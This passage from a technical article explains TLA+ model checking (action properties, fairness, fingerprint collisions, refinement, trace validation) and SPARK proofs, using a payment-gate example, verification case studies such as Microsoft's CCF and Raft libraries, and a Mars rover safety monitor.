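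With its default settings, TLC will report a deadlock in the model above before it finds the late payment. A deadlock is a state from which no action is possible, and the idle, frozen state is one. TLC reaches that state first because it is one step from the start. Stuttering doesn't count as a possible action here, since TLC computes the next states from `Next` alone.

Here the "deadlock" is a gate that the operator has permanently switched off. The user can turn the deadlock check off, or add an action that lets a frozen gate stay as it is. The second option takes a little more work but keeps the check active for all other states, where getting stuck would be a real fault.

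### Why an invariant cannot catch the late payment

Most TLA+ users begin with invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. TLC will report that the model violates the obvious one, "the payment is never done while the freeze is on".

Suppose the engineer repairs `Execute` by adding the condition `frozen = FALSE`. This removes the step in the fifth row of the table. TLC will still report a violation of the invariant for the run Check, Execute, Freeze, even though it is acceptable for the operator to freeze the gate after the payment has gone out. The same six states are reachable in the faulty and repaired models, so no invariant over `phase` and `frozen` can distinguish them.

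An engineer who trusted the invariant might make it pass by forbidding `Freeze` once a payment is done. TLC would then find no error, but the model would no longer cover the case where an operator presses the switch after a payment.

The property has to concern the step at which the payment goes out:

```tla
NoLateRun ==
  [][(phase = "checked" /\ phase' = "done") => ~frozen]_vars
```

The arrow `=>` means "implies" and `~` means "not". Every step that takes the payment from checked to done must start with the freeze off. TLA+ users call a condition on single steps, like this one, an action property. The faulty model violates this property and the repaired one satisfies it.

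Another way is to record the relevant history in an extra variable. Suppose the model has a variable `late` that starts as false, and `Execute` copies the value of `frozen` into it. The rule then becomes an ordinary invariant, "`late` is false". The faulty model has seven reachable states, because "done, frozen" splits into a harmless state and a harmful one. The repaired model still has six. Learn TLA+'s *Auxiliary Variables* uses the same technique for rules that stop applying once some event happens. Such variables exist only for the check, much like ghost code in SPARK.

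### What counts as one step

In the model, the repaired `Execute` tests the switch and makes the payment in a single step, so nothing can happen between the two. In the SPARK version with a protected object, the payment had to come later, outside the indivisible operation.

A more detailed model would replace `Execute` with two actions, `Start` and `Transfer`. `Start` requires the freeze to be off, and `Transfer` requires only that the payment has started. This allows the run Check, Start, Freeze, Transfer, in which the money again leaves during the freeze. The model therefore satisfies the rule "no payment starts during a freeze" but violates the rule "no money leaves during a freeze", and it can't satisfy the second rule unless the bank offers some way to cancel.

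A model check covers every order of the steps in the model, but it doesn't cover the order of events within a step. An engineer who merges two operations into one action assumes that nothing can happen between them in the real system. TLC can't test that assumption because it examines only the model.

### Liveness and fairness

A gate that never pays satisfies `NoLateRun`. To rule it out, the specification could include a liveness property: once a payment has passed its checks, the gate eventually either pays or freezes. In TLA+ this is

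```tla
(phase = "checked") ~> (phase = "done" \/ frozen)
```

where `~>` reads "leads to". TLC will report that even the repaired model violates it. In the counterexample, `Check` happens and then every further step is a stuttering step, so the payment remains checked forever. Every state and every step in this run is permitted, since `Spec` describes what the gate may do and never requires it to do anything.

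A fairness assumption adds the missing requirement. Weak fairness of an action means that if the action stays possible without interruption from some point on, it happens again and again. With ◇ for "eventually", it reads:

> ◇□(the action is possible) ⇒ □◇(the action happens)

The engineer adds the assumption by writing `Spec /\ WF_vars(Execute)`. A payment then cannot remain checked forever with the freeze off, because `Execute` would stay possible all that time without happening, which the assumption rules out. Either `Execute` happens or the operator freezes the gate first, so the liveness property holds.

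Assuming fairness of `Freeze` would also make the property true, but that means assuming the operator will always press the switch eventually. Fairness is appropriate only for actions that the software itself can be relied on to take. Khan left the liveness of approvals out of the specification for this reason.

The repair has a drawback that only a liveness property reveals. With fairness of `Execute`, the faulty model satisfies the stronger property "checked leads to done", because even a frozen gate eventually pays. The repaired model violates this property, as it should, so a team that insisted on it would be requiring the faulty behavior.

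If the operator could repeatedly turn the freeze off and on again, weak fairness would no longer guarantee even one payment, because `Execute` would keep becoming possible but never stay possible. Strong fairness covers this case by requiring that an action that becomes possible infinitely often also happens infinitely often. This is a stronger assumption, and a scheduler that happened to check the gate only while it was frozen would violate it.

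Liveness checks take TLC longer than safety checks. A run that violates a liveness property is infinite, so in a finite model TLC looks for a path into a loop that the system can repeat forever. In the example above, the loop is a single state that the system never leaves.

### How a fingerprint can hide a state

TLC stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state it reaches instead of a full copy. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC treats the later one as already explored and drops it. It may then miss states that follow from it, including a violation, and still report no error.

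Markus Kuppe, one of TLC's developers, gave the tool's estimate of this risk in reply to McCauliff (2019), *Fingerprint collision probability?*:

> distinct × (generated − distinct) / 2⁶⁴

"Generated" is the number of states TLC computed, counting repeats, and "distinct" is the number it treated as different. Their difference is the number of times TLC discarded a state as already seen. Under the formula, each discard has a distinct / 2⁶⁴ chance of being a mistake.

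In the faulty freeze model, TLC generates 7 states (the initial state and the results of six steps), of which 6 are distinct. The estimated probability that a fingerprint collision hid a state is therefore 6 × (7 − 6) / 2⁶⁴, or about 3 in 10¹⁹. In the repaired model both counts are 6, so the estimate is zero. TLC never discards a generated state as a duplicate there, so a collision can't hide one.

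The risk grows quickly with the size of the model. Suppose the repaired gate handles several payments at once, each with its own phase, under one shared freeze. With 10 payments, the model has 118,098 distinct states and the estimated risk is about 2 in a billion. With 15, it has nearly 29 million states and the estimate is about 1 in 5,000. With 20, it has almost 7 billion states and the formula gives 16, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

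TLC also prints a second estimate, based on the gap between the two closest fingerprints in the run. A very small gap suggests that a collision is more likely than the formula implies. Kuppe writes that deciding whether the risk is low enough takes engineering judgment, and suggests repeating the check with a different fingerprint function. If the number of distinct states is the same, a collision is very unlikely to have hidden a state. For models with up to a few million states, a missed fault is far more likely to come from a mistake in the specification than from a collision.

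### Small instances

A TLA+ specification can leave the number of payments unspecified, but TLC needs a definite number. It also needs every variable to range over finitely many values, so a queue that could grow without limit needs a maximum length. TLC's result applies only to the chosen number of payments and maximum queue length.

Each additional payment triples the gate's number of states, which shows why engineers keep instances small. Two payments give 18 states, five give 486, and 20 give the 7 billion mentioned above. If the user declares the payments interchangeable, TLC keeps only one state from each group of states that differ only in which payment is which. That reduces the 486 states to 42. However, with this option, TLC's liveness checks can miss errors or report false ones.

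Lamport holds that checking very small instances is highly effective at finding errors, but that someone has to judge whether it gives enough confidence in the full system. A model of the gate with one payment can reveal the late freeze, but not the other ordering fault described earlier, in which an old "pass" counts for a new recipient, because that fault requires two payments. There is no general rule for how many payments are enough. Engineers usually start with the smallest instance that makes sense and enlarge it until the check takes too long.

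Limits can also hide violations of liveness properties. For example, a counter might start at 0 and repeatedly increase by 2, with a fairness assumption that it never stops. The claim that it eventually equals 1 is false. To get a finite model, the user caps the counter at, say, 10. In every run that TLC can then construct, the counter gets stuck at some value, which breaks the fairness assumption, so TLC disregards the run and reports no error. A sensible precaution is to have TLC check a liveness property known to be false and see whether it reports an error.

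For instances too large to explore completely, TLC can generate random runs instead. *TLC simulation mode* (Davis, 2026) reports Igor Konnov's finding that even long random simulation does not find bugs reliably and cannot replace an exhaustive check. Random search is poor at finding faults that need one particular long sequence of steps.

### Apalache and TLAPS

Apalache, another model checker for TLA+, translates the specification into logical formulas for an SMT solver, the kind of program that GNATprove uses, instead of listing states one by one. A single formula can cover a huge range of values, so Apalache need not check every amount between zero and two billion separately. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses of Apalache: exploring runs up to a bounded length, and checking whether an invariant is inductive.

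Apalache can miss violations that occur beyond its bound on length. In the freeze model, the late payment happens at the third step, so Apalache would find no violation of `NoLateRun` with a bound of two steps. A bound of 20 steps would have missed the PaxosLease violations described earlier.

An inductive invariant avoids this limit. It must hold in every initial state, and every step from a state where it holds must lead to a state where it holds. It then holds in runs of every length, for the same reason that a SPARK loop invariant covers any number of iterations. In the repaired gate, "`late` is false" is inductive. It is false at the start, `Check` and `Freeze` do not change it, and `Execute` sets it to the value of `frozen`, which must be false for `Execute` to happen. Apalache can check this by exploring a single step from an arbitrary state that satisfies the invariant.

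TLAPS, the TLA+ Proof System, also removes the limit on instance size. The user writes a proof, and TLAPS splits it into proof obligations and passes them to SMT solvers and other provers. The argument about `late` does not depend on the number of payments, so a TLAPS proof of it would hold for any number of them.

Most properties need more than this because they hold in all reachable states but are not inductive. Cheng and colleagues give an example from a model of Raft, a protocol by which a group of servers elects a leader. The property is that no two servers lead in the same term, a numbered period of leadership. One cannot show that each step preserves it, because the property alone includes nothing about how a server becomes leader. The proof uses a stronger invariant, that every leader has votes from a quorum and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two quorums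 share at least one server, so if two servers led in the same term, some server would have voted for both, which the invariant rules out.

Finding such a strengthening is the hard part. Lamport writes that most engineers use model checkers because they generally don't have time for machine-checked proofs, though Cheng and colleagues report that AI agents have begun to write TLAPS proofs. When a proof fails, TLC and Apalache can still help, because a counterexample to a proposed invariant shows which condition is missing.

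### What TLA+ cannot express directly

*What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) describes which properties TLA+ cannot express. Hillel Wayne, who has taught TLA+ for years, wrote the article in September 2026 in response to a surge of enthusiasm for TLA+. The creator of the programming tool Claude Code had mentioned that an AI model used TLA+ to find race conditions (faults in the order of events).

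The main limit of a TLA+ model check is that it covers only properties of individual runs. A system satisfies such a property if every run does, so a statement that some run exists, or that compares one run with another, is not a TLA+ property.

"The gate can pay an invoice" is true if the payment goes out in at least one possible run. To check this kind of statement, Lamport recommends the workaround of asking TLC to check the opposite claim. Here, the user has TLC check the invariant "the phase is never done". TLC reports a violation with the run Check, Execute, which shows that payment is possible. Had TLC reported no violation, the gate in the model would never pay, and passing the safety checks would be worthless. TLC's coverage figures can reveal a similar problem, since an action that TLC has used zero times usually indicates an error in the specification, according to the help page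 *Model Checking Results Page*.

This trick shows only that payment is possible from the start. Showing that something remains possible from every reachable state takes more work. Lamport does this by finding fairness assumptions under which the event must keep happening. If it must keep happening under those assumptions, then it is possible from every reachable state even without them.

Statements that compare runs are called hyperproperties. Wayne's example is a phone whose energy-saving mode must never use more power than its normal mode. Refuting this takes two runs with the same actions in different modes. Many secrecy requirements have the same form. If an agent must not be able to learn one customer's balance from the gate's answers to another customer's requests, then the agent must get exactly the same answers in any two runs that differ only in that balance.

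The workaround is self-composition, in which the model contains two copies of the system, so a comparison of two runs becomes an ordinary property of the pair. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extend this technique to a larger class of hyperproperties, including all those they had seen that express security conditions. Model checking with self-composition takes a lot of computation, because two copies of a gate with 10 payments can have up to 118,098² combined states, about 14 billion.

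Statistical claims, such as "95% of requests get an answer within five milliseconds", also concern a whole collection of runs. Vanlightly and Kuppe, in *Obtaining statistical properties by simulating specs with TLC*, have TLC generate many random runs and gather statistics from them, for instance to compare two variants of an algorithm. The figures are realistic only if the engineer gives each step a realistic probability. If every possible step in the freeze model were equally likely, the operator would freeze the gate before the payment in three runs out of four.

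A TLA+ property can describe a single state or step, but it cannot directly describe a longer sequence of steps. Wayne gives the example of "pressing delete and then undo restores the original", which spans two steps. Adding a variable that records the history solves this, as `late` did for the freeze. Wayne also says that TLA+ cannot define properties of floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors in a motor controller need a different tool.

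TLA+ represents the order of events but has no built-in clock. Many systems don't need one. For example, if a program resends a message after a timeout, the model can let the timeout happen at any moment, because correctness doesn't depend on when it happens. Leases do depend on timing, as the PaxosLease checks showed.

When safety depends on timing, Lamport keeps the current time in an ordinary variable and adds an action that advances it. One example is Fischer's algorithm, which lets only one process at a time use a shared resource. A process that finds the resource free must write its name in a shared variable within a set time. It then waits longer than that and checks the variable again. If its name is still there, it may proceed, because any other process that found the resource free must have written its name by then. The model blocks the second check until the minimum wait has passed,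 and it stops the clock from passing the write deadline until the process has written its name.

A condition on the clock is an assumption about the real system. For example, the robot arm must come to rest within 100 milliseconds of an emergency stop. If the model's clock cannot pass 100 milliseconds until the arm is at rest, the property holds by assumption and the check is pointless. The engineer should instead enter the known limits of the parts, such as 20 milliseconds for the signal and 60 for the brake, and use TLC to check whether the whole sequence meets the deadline.

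Contradictory limits are worse because they can stop the model's clock. If some action must happen within 10 milliseconds but may not happen before 20, the clock can never get past 10, so TLC will never find a missed deadline after that point. Lamport therefore advises checking that time in the model can always keep advancing. TLC also requires time to advance in whole units. Time must have a maximum too, unless the model lets TLC treat states that differ only by a shift in time as the same. Lamport knows of only one case in which anyone used TLA to check a real-time property of a commercial system, and considers it unclear how useful the TLA+ tools are for such work.

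## Using both on one system, and checking that code follows the model

A payment gate must calculate correctly and keep events in a safe order, so it is a good candidate for both tools. Few published accounts describe using SPARK and TLA+ on the same programs. *Assessing Formal Verification in SPARK* (Blanovschi, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is the fullest. It covers two sorting algorithms and a hash map, which run as a single sequence of instructions, and a message channel and a task scheduler, in which several tasks run at once.

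### Sorting and storing in SPARK

The contract for a sorting procedure must require the result to be in order and to contain the same items as before, each the same number of times. A procedure that overwrote every item with zero would satisfy the first requirement alone, and one that did nothing would satisfy the second.

Insertion sort takes one item at a time and inserts it in the right place among those already sorted. GNATprove proved the whole contract from Blanovschi's loop invariants, which state that the array is sorted up to the current position and still contains the same items.

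Quicksort was harder. It picks one item, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and calls itself on each side. The contract guarantees that each call preserves the items on its side, but the solvers could not carry this over to the rest of the proof, even after several hours. Blanovschi therefore added the missing fact with `pragma Assume`. The fact is very probably true, but assuming it leaves the proof, strictly speaking, incomplete, even though the thesis lists quicksort among the programs with full functional correctness.

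The hash map stores values under keys, in a fixed number of buckets of fixed size. The contract for insertion requires that the map contain the new key with its value and that all other entries stay unchanged. Without the second condition, an insertion that erased every other entry would meet the contract. The proof assumes that the hash function, which picks the bucket, always gives the same result for the same key. Users of the map supply this function, and Blanovschi found no way to make SPARK enforce this assumption.

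### A channel and a scheduler in both languages

In the message channel, any task can publish messages, and two subscribers read them. A protected object holds a buffer of limited size, the number of the latest message, and the number of the last message each subscriber has read. When the buffer is full, new messages overwrite the oldest.

SPARK ruled out data races here but could not do much more. According to Blanovschi, contracts may not refer to a protected object's private variables, so there was no way to state what reading a message does to them. SPARK also cannot express liveness, as explained earlier. The obvious liveness property, that every subscriber eventually gets every message, is false anyway, because a slow subscriber loses messages. Blanovschi instead required the following for every subscriber and every message:

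> ◇(□ delivered ∨ □ missed)

The message eventually becomes either permanently delivered or permanently missed. This depends on the fairness assumption that some task keeps polling each subscriber. The TLA+ model treats each read as a single step because only one task at a time can use the protected object. TLC visited 871,132 states, 386,111 of them distinct, and found no violation.

The scheduler distributes many small tasks among a few workers, each with its own queue. An idle worker takes tasks from a shared global queue or, if that is empty, steals some from another worker. The specification requires that a ready task eventually runs, a task waiting for data doesn't run, a finished task never runs again, and no task disappears. With one worker, TLC generated 253 million states, about 100 million of them distinct. The chance that a fingerprint collision hid a state was about 1 in 1,200,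 by the formula given earlier.

For the first property, Blanovschi wrote a separate, simpler model in which a ready task must run within 11 × workers × tasks turns, or 66 turns for one worker and six tasks. TLC found no violation with one worker. With two workers, Blanovschi stopped the search before it finished, after 444 million distinct states, and argued by hand that stealing cannot make any task wait longer than the bound, because a worker steals only tasks that have already had their turn in the current round.

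That argument is plausible, but it assumes that workers affect each other only through stealing, when they also share the global queue. If two workers could take the same task from that queue at the same moment, checking a model with one worker would never reveal it. Blanovschi concludes, on a poster about the project, that the combination covers all safety and liveness properties, but these runs don't support a claim that broad.

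| Program | Executable lines | Lines after SPARK verification | Lines of TLA+ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 100 | 838 | – | 8.4 |
| Quicksort | 70 | 966 | – | 13.8 |
| Hash map | 100 | 644 | – | 6.4 |
| Message channel | 100 | – | 170 | 1.7 |
| Scheduler, full model | 2,487 | – | 4,249 | 1.7 |
| Scheduler, fairness model | 2,487 | – | 3,164 | 1.3 |

Blanovschi estimates 6 to 10 lines of SPARK specification per executable line for sequential code, although quicksort needed more, and about 1.7 lines of TLA+ per executable line for concurrent code. The SPARK lines support a proof about the code itself, while the TLA+ lines describe a model that may or may not match the code, so the lower figure doesn't mean that TLA+ gives the same assurance for less work. The thesis also gives no SPARK line count for the two concurrent programs, so none of the five programs has both a full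 functional proof and a model check.

The thesis shows that one undergraduate can learn both tools and apply them to a program of 2,500 lines. Blanovschi estimates that becoming productive in SPARK takes weeks rather than months. The thesis cannot show how many faults the models prevent, because it did not compare the project with a similar one that relied on tests. One person also wrote the code, the contracts and the models, so the same misunderstanding could easily have entered all three.

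### A difference of one

Only Blanovschi's own care connects the TLA+ models to the Ada code, and the thesis contains a small example of what can go wrong. Suppose the message channel's buffer can hold four messages, five have been sent, and a subscriber has read none. Message 5 has overwritten message 1. In the TLA+ model, the subscriber skips to message 2 and message 1 counts as missed.

The thesis also describes the Ada code in words, and the test in that description differs by one. The subscriber skips ahead only if its next message number is less than 5 − 4 = 1. That number is 1, so the subscriber reads the slot where message 1 used to be and gets message 5. It later gets message 5 again, never gets message 1, and gets no report that it missed a message.

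The description is rough, and the code may well contain the right test. TLC can't determine whether it does. Copying the faulty test into the model wouldn't help either, because the full model tracks message numbers but never reads the buffer's contents. It would count message 1 as delivered and satisfy every property.

### One protected operation for each step

Careful design can make the match between code and model much easier to check. For the payment gate, a protected object can hold the model's two variables and offer one operation for each of its actions:

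```ada
type Phase_Type is (Idle, Checked, Done);

procedure Try_Execute
  (Phase : in out Phase_Type; Frozen : Boolean; Go : out Boolean)
with Post =>
  Go = (Phase'Old = Checked and not Frozen)
  and Phase = (if Go then Done else Phase'Old);

protected State is
   procedure Check (R : Results);
   procedure Freeze;
   procedure Execute (Go : out Boolean);
private
   Phase  : Phase_Type := Idle;
   Frozen : Boolean    := False;
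end State;
```

`Check` calls the earlier function `Decide` and, if the answer is True and the payment is idle, changes the phase to `Checked`. `Execute` passes the two private variables to `Try_Execute`, an ordinary procedure. This gets round the restriction that Blanovschi met, because the contract refers only to parameters. The parts correspond as follows:

| TLA+ model | SPARK code |
|---|---|
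| Variables `phase` and `frozen` | Private variables `Phase` and `Frozen` |
| `Init` | The initial values of those variables |
| Actions `Check`, `Freeze` and `Execute` | One protected procedure each |
| `phase` and `phase'` | `Phase'Old` and `Phase` in the postcondition |
| Stuttering step | A call that changes neither variable |

The postcondition of `Try_Execute` is nearly the same as the repaired TLA+ action. If the payment has passed its checks and the freeze is off, the phase becomes done. Otherwise, nothing changes.

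Now suppose a programmer splits `Execute` into two protected operations, perhaps because another part of the program also needs to read the switch:

```ada
State.Read_Switch (F);
if not F then
   State.Mark_Done;
end if;
```

GNATprove can prove that the code behind `Read_Switch` returns the position of the switch and that the code behind `Mark_Done` changes a checked payment to done. Both proofs are correct, but the operator can turn on the freeze between the two calls, and then the late payment happens again.

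Two tasks that perform m and n indivisible operations can interleave in (m+n)!/(m!·n!) ways. A single `Execute` and a single `Freeze` can occur in two orders, both acceptable. The split adds a third order, which is harmful.

TLC will still approve the old model, which now describes a program that no longer exists. To match the code, the model needs an extra phase, here called cleared, between reading the switch and making the payment:

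```tla
ReadSwitch == /\ phase = "checked" /\ frozen = FALSE
              /\ phase' = "cleared" /\ frozen' = frozen

MarkDone == /\ phase = "cleared"
            /\ phase' = "done" /\ frozen' = frozen
```

Even this model passes the check at first. `NoLateRun` applies only to steps from checked to done, and the new model has no such steps, so the property holds vacuously. The engineer has to rewrite the property to cover every step that ends in done. TLC then reports the run Check, ReadSwitch, Freeze, MarkDone as a violation.

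Mismatches of this kind are common in large systems. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes one in ZooKeeper, which helps groups of servers coordinate. For speed, ZooKeeper carries out a single protocol step as several concurrent operations, so a model of the protocol alone cannot reveal bugs that arise when those operations interleave. The paper also found such gaps to be common in other projects' TLA+ specifications.

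### Refinement

A program refines a model if every run of the program is also a run of the model, once someone has translated the program's data into the model's variables. In TLA+ this is an implication, I ⇒ S, where I describes the implementation and S the specification. The implication can hold even when the program takes more steps than the model, because S allows stuttering steps, which leave the model's variables unchanged, as in the example of the clock that also shows seconds.

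In the two-operation gate, for example, the phase cleared translates to checked, since the payment has not gone out yet. `ReadSwitch` then changes nothing in the simpler model, so it is a stuttering step, and `MarkDone` becomes a step from checked to done. `MarkDone` can happen during a freeze, when the repaired `Execute` cannot, so the implication is false and TLC can produce a run that violates it. A refinement check would have caught the late payment without anyone rewriting `NoLateRun`.

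However, the result depends on the translation. The earlier model with separate `Start` and `Transfer` steps refines the repaired gate if "started" translates as "done", but not if it translates as "checked". Under the first translation the proof is valid, but "done" means only that the bank has received an order, and money can still leave during a freeze.

TLC can compare two TLA+ models in this way, but Ada or C++ code would first need its own mathematical description. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) calls a full chain of refinement proofs from design to code daunting, partly because ordinary programming languages give no explicit control over what counts as one indivisible step.

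A few research projects have verified systems all the way from protocol to code. *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three such systems. None were in the protocols, and most were in the few hundred lines that connected verified code to unverified parts such as the operating system. Proving that code follows the model is still an open problem for newer tools. TLA-Verus translates TLA+ models into input for a Rust verifier so that AI agents can write proofs about them, but *TLA-Verus* (Metadata, 2026), a blog post on the tool, points out that it has no proof that any code refines the translated model.

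The gate is small enough that a person can show by hand that its code follows the model. The initial values of the protected object satisfy `Init`. Each operation either does what the matching action allows or changes nothing, and no two operations overlap. So every run of the object is a run of the model. GNATprove can prove the contracts, but a person has to compare three of them with their matching actions. The argument doesn't cover code outside the object, including whether the program ever pays without calling `Execute` first.

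### Trace validation

Most systems are too large for this, and their engineers compare recorded runs with the model instead. Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues (2024), in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*, break trace validation into four steps:

1. Each part of the program logs an entry when it completes something that corresponds to a step of the model.
2. The engineers merge these logs into a single log in the right order.
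3. They write a trace specification, which has the model's actions but allows each one only if it matches the next line of the log.
4. TLC searches for a run of the model that matches the whole log.

A log rarely records every variable, so it fits a set of possible runs, T. If S is the set of runs the model allows, the log passes when T and S share at least one run.

Suppose the gate with two operations produces the log `Check`, `Freeze`, `Execute`, where `Execute` marks the moment the payment is done. After the first two lines, the repaired model is in the state checked and frozen. It doesn't allow `Execute` from that state, so validation fails at the third line. Because the failure means that no run of the model matches the whole log, there is no counterexample to read. Engineers instead look at the longest run that matches the start of the log and work out whether the code, the model or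 the logging is wrong.

If the operator's task logs the freeze a moment after turning it on, the log might read Check, Execute, Freeze, which the model allows, even though the freeze came before Execute. Each protected operation should therefore write its own log entry before it ends, and write it to memory, because it is not allowed to wait for a disk.

Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches between the code and the model in every program they tried. In one program, a manager commits a transaction after all participants have reported that they are ready. If the implementation only counts reports, it counts a participant twice when that participant sends its report twice, and the manager may commit too early. Trace validation caught this error reliably.

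They also measured how recording less in the log affects checking. With 16 participants and a 90-line log, TLC explored 91 states when the log recorded all variables and events. When the log recorded only event names, TLC explored 557,000 states with depth-first search, which follows one run as far as it can before trying another. Its usual breadth-first search did not finish within an hour. A log that omits values can also let a faulty run pass, because TLC may fill in values that fit the model but never occurred.

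### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) underlies a cloud service that keeps tamper-proof records. Its servers agree on the order of transactions through a protocol that began as Raft but has since changed so much that Raft's proofs no longer apply. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe how they modelled the protocol after it was in use. Before they began trace validation in 2023, they were fixing safety violations that existed only in the model, while the code had bugs that the model could not show.

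Adding 15 log statements to the C++ code took about a day. Getting most logs to match the model took about two engineer-months. Much of that time went into improving TLC and working out whether the code or the model was wrong in each mismatch. A second, simpler model later took about one engineer-week.

The whole effort, which also included model checking and simulation, found six serious bugs, five that violated safety and one that violated liveness. In one case, trace validation exposed a mismatch in a number that the leader keeps for each follower to record how far their logs agree. The number could decrease in the code but not in the model. This alone did not show that the code was wrong, but after the engineers changed one line of the model to match the code, simulation with TLC found a run of 34 states in which the leader treated transactions as final too early. A 150-line test then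 reproduced the fault in the real program.

Tests had missed some of these bugs even while triggering them. One existing test made a server discard entries that it should have kept, but the test's checks were too weak to detect the error. In another case, the engineers merged a bug fix that had passed every test. Months later, trace validation required them to model that part of the program more precisely, and simulation then showed that the fix was itself unsafe.

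Trace validation now runs automatically whenever CCF's developers change the code. It covers only test runs, not the live service, because production builds omit the log statements. Logging is harder in some systems. Howard and colleagues recount that engineers at MongoDB found a real bug when they tried the method on their database server, but had trouble recording a consistent state and matching the program's steps to the model's.

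### Two Raft libraries in 2026

Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (November 2026) combines trace validation with proofs to study two production Raft libraries, one from etcd and one from HashiCorp. Antithesis sells a testing platform that runs distributed systems in simulation and injects faults such as crashes. Raft itself has been proved correct, but the company's engineers had found bugs in every major implementation they tested, because the implementations change or extend the protocol.

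An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, wrote TLA+ models from the libraries' code. People chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. The team then alternated between model checking, simulated test runs and proof attempts, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. They patched the code and corrected the models until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the models.

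The method is strong because the model must be permissive enough to match logs from the real libraries and strict enough to be proved safe. A model that allowed everything would match any log, but nobody could prove it safe. Those logs would not match a model that allowed only textbook Raft, even though that model would be easy to prove safe.

The proofs establish, among other things, that each term has at most one leader and that no two servers apply different entries at the same position in the log. Antithesis claims this only for the designs of the two libraries, with the fixes applied, and only for the features in the models. For example, the etcd model includes changes to the group of servers, but the HashiCorp model does not. The proofs cover every run of the models, but the evidence that the code follows the models comes only from the runs that the simulator produced.

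The link between the model and the code also needs maintenance. Cirstea and colleagues report that the etcd project had adopted trace validation by 2024, but Antithesis describes the TLA+ model in etcd's repository as out of date.

### What the logs leave unchecked

Trace validation covers only recorded runs. Kuppe argues in *Trace Validation* that this need not be a serious limitation if the runs are diverse enough, and CCF's bugs support that. But trace validation is poorly suited to rare timing faults. Suppose the gap between `Read_Switch` and `Mark_Done` lasts 10 microseconds, and each test turns on the freeze at a random moment within one second. Each test then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the gap, so 10,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of hitting it at all. A test that pauses the payment task between the two calls would hit it every time, and simulators that control the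 order of events can do this systematically.

The method cannot check liveness either, because no finite log can show that a liveness property is violated, and Cirstea and colleagues leave liveness out of their comparison. The method also misses anything that has no log statement. If a payment tool bypasses the gate, the payment does not appear in the gate's log, so the log still matches the model.

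Cirstea and colleagues plan to study whether the comparison could run while a program operates and block any step that the model does not allow. For a gate, this would add a check of live payments against the model. Every payment would also pass through one more piece of software, and someone would have to decide whether payments are allowed or blocked when that software fails.

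## Control software and infrastructure: case studies and field records

Control software acts on the physical world, so proofs about it need assumptions about that world. AdaCore's Mars rover, a small demonstration vehicle, is an example. Its only sensor is a sonar on a rotating mast. In autonomous mode the rover drives itself and looks for obstacles, and in remote-control mode a person steers it. Tony Aiello, AdaCore's product manager for SPARK, described the work in *Let’s Write a Safety Monitor for a Mars Rover!* (2025). A four-part magazine series covers the same work, starting with Electronic Design's *Demonstrating SPARK with a Mars Rover (Part 1)* (2026).

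### A rover that "cannot crash"

The requirement in words is that the rover must not drive straight forward when an obstacle is closer than a safety threshold. Slightly shortened, the SPARK version is:

```ada
function Cannot_Crash return Boolean is
  (if Get_Sonar_Distance < Safety_Distance
     and then Get_Turn = Straight
   then Get_Power (Left) <= 0 and then Get_Power (Right) <= 0);
```

The safety distance is 20 units. The `Get` functions are ghost functions without bodies that represent the last sonar reading and the last wheel commands. The contracts of the procedures that operate the hardware specify what these functions return, which GNATprove assumes without proof.

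The contract guarantees less than the name suggests. As the series acknowledges, an obstacle could roll into the rover's path, the motors could stick at full power, or the sonar could miss something. The definition itself doesn't restrict turning, so a rover that curves into a wall satisfies it. It also refers to the last reading, however old, so a program that measured 100 units once and never took another reading could drive forward forever without violating it.

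Electronic Design's *Demonstrating SPARK with a Mars Rover (Part 2)* explains why GNATprove could not prove the property for remote-control mode. In each loop iteration, the program reads the sonar, ignores the forward button if an obstacle is too close, and works out a command. It changes the motors only if the command differs from the previous one, which is initially "none". If the rover is already driving towards a rock when this mode starts and nobody presses a button, the new command is also "none", so the program leaves the motors unchanged and the rover keeps driving.

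This could not happen in the demonstration, because autonomous mode always stops the motors before it hands over control. But nobody had written that requirement down, and a team that reused the remote-control code elsewhere could easily have broken it. Testing the complete rover would not have revealed the problem, since the rover never enters the dangerous state. Aiello changed the initial "previous command" to a special invalid value, so the first round now always sets the motors.

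AdaCore's *Using SPARK to Prove AoRTE in Robot Navigation Software* describes how researchers translated three C programs for robot navigation into SPARK. Ordinary tests with Ada's run-time checks switched on exposed errors, such as an access to element −1 of an array, that were also in the widely used C versions. The proofs found no other errors, but they uncovered hidden assumptions about how the programs' parameters relate to each other.

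### The rover's speed as an assumption

The first version of the rover proof did not establish the property while the rover was driving forward. The driving procedure ends when a sonar reading falls below a threshold, now 40 units, and the next procedure stops the motors. The program takes a reading roughly every 40 milliseconds. The rover is much too slow for the distance to fall from 41 to 19 between two readings, but GNATprove cannot rule this out because the code does not specify how fast the motors move the rover.

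In AdaCore's *Revisiting the Mars Rover Safety Monitor* (2025), Aiello first tried assuming that no reading is ever below 20. The proof then succeeded, but it would also have succeeded if somebody had mistakenly set the interval between readings to four seconds. A better assumption limits the speed:

> new reading ≥ last reading − maximum speed × interval

The rover's measured top speed is 0.012 units per millisecond, and the code allows for 0.015. In 40 milliseconds the rover covers at most 0.6 units, so a reading of 40 or more cannot be followed by one below 39. If readings were four seconds apart, the rover could cover 60 units between them, and the proof would correctly fail.

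Aiello notes that the proof still relies on two unproved conditions, that the sonar detects obstacles straight ahead and that no more than the stated interval has passed since the last reading. The first is doubtful because the mast swings while the rover drives. If the sonar turns from open ground to a rock 10 units away, the reading can drop from 100 to 10 in one step, which makes the assumed inequality false. The rover then briefly drives forward with a reading below 20, violating the property despite the proof, until the next procedure stops it. The code responds reasonably, but a plausible assumption about physics can fail because of how a sensor moves.

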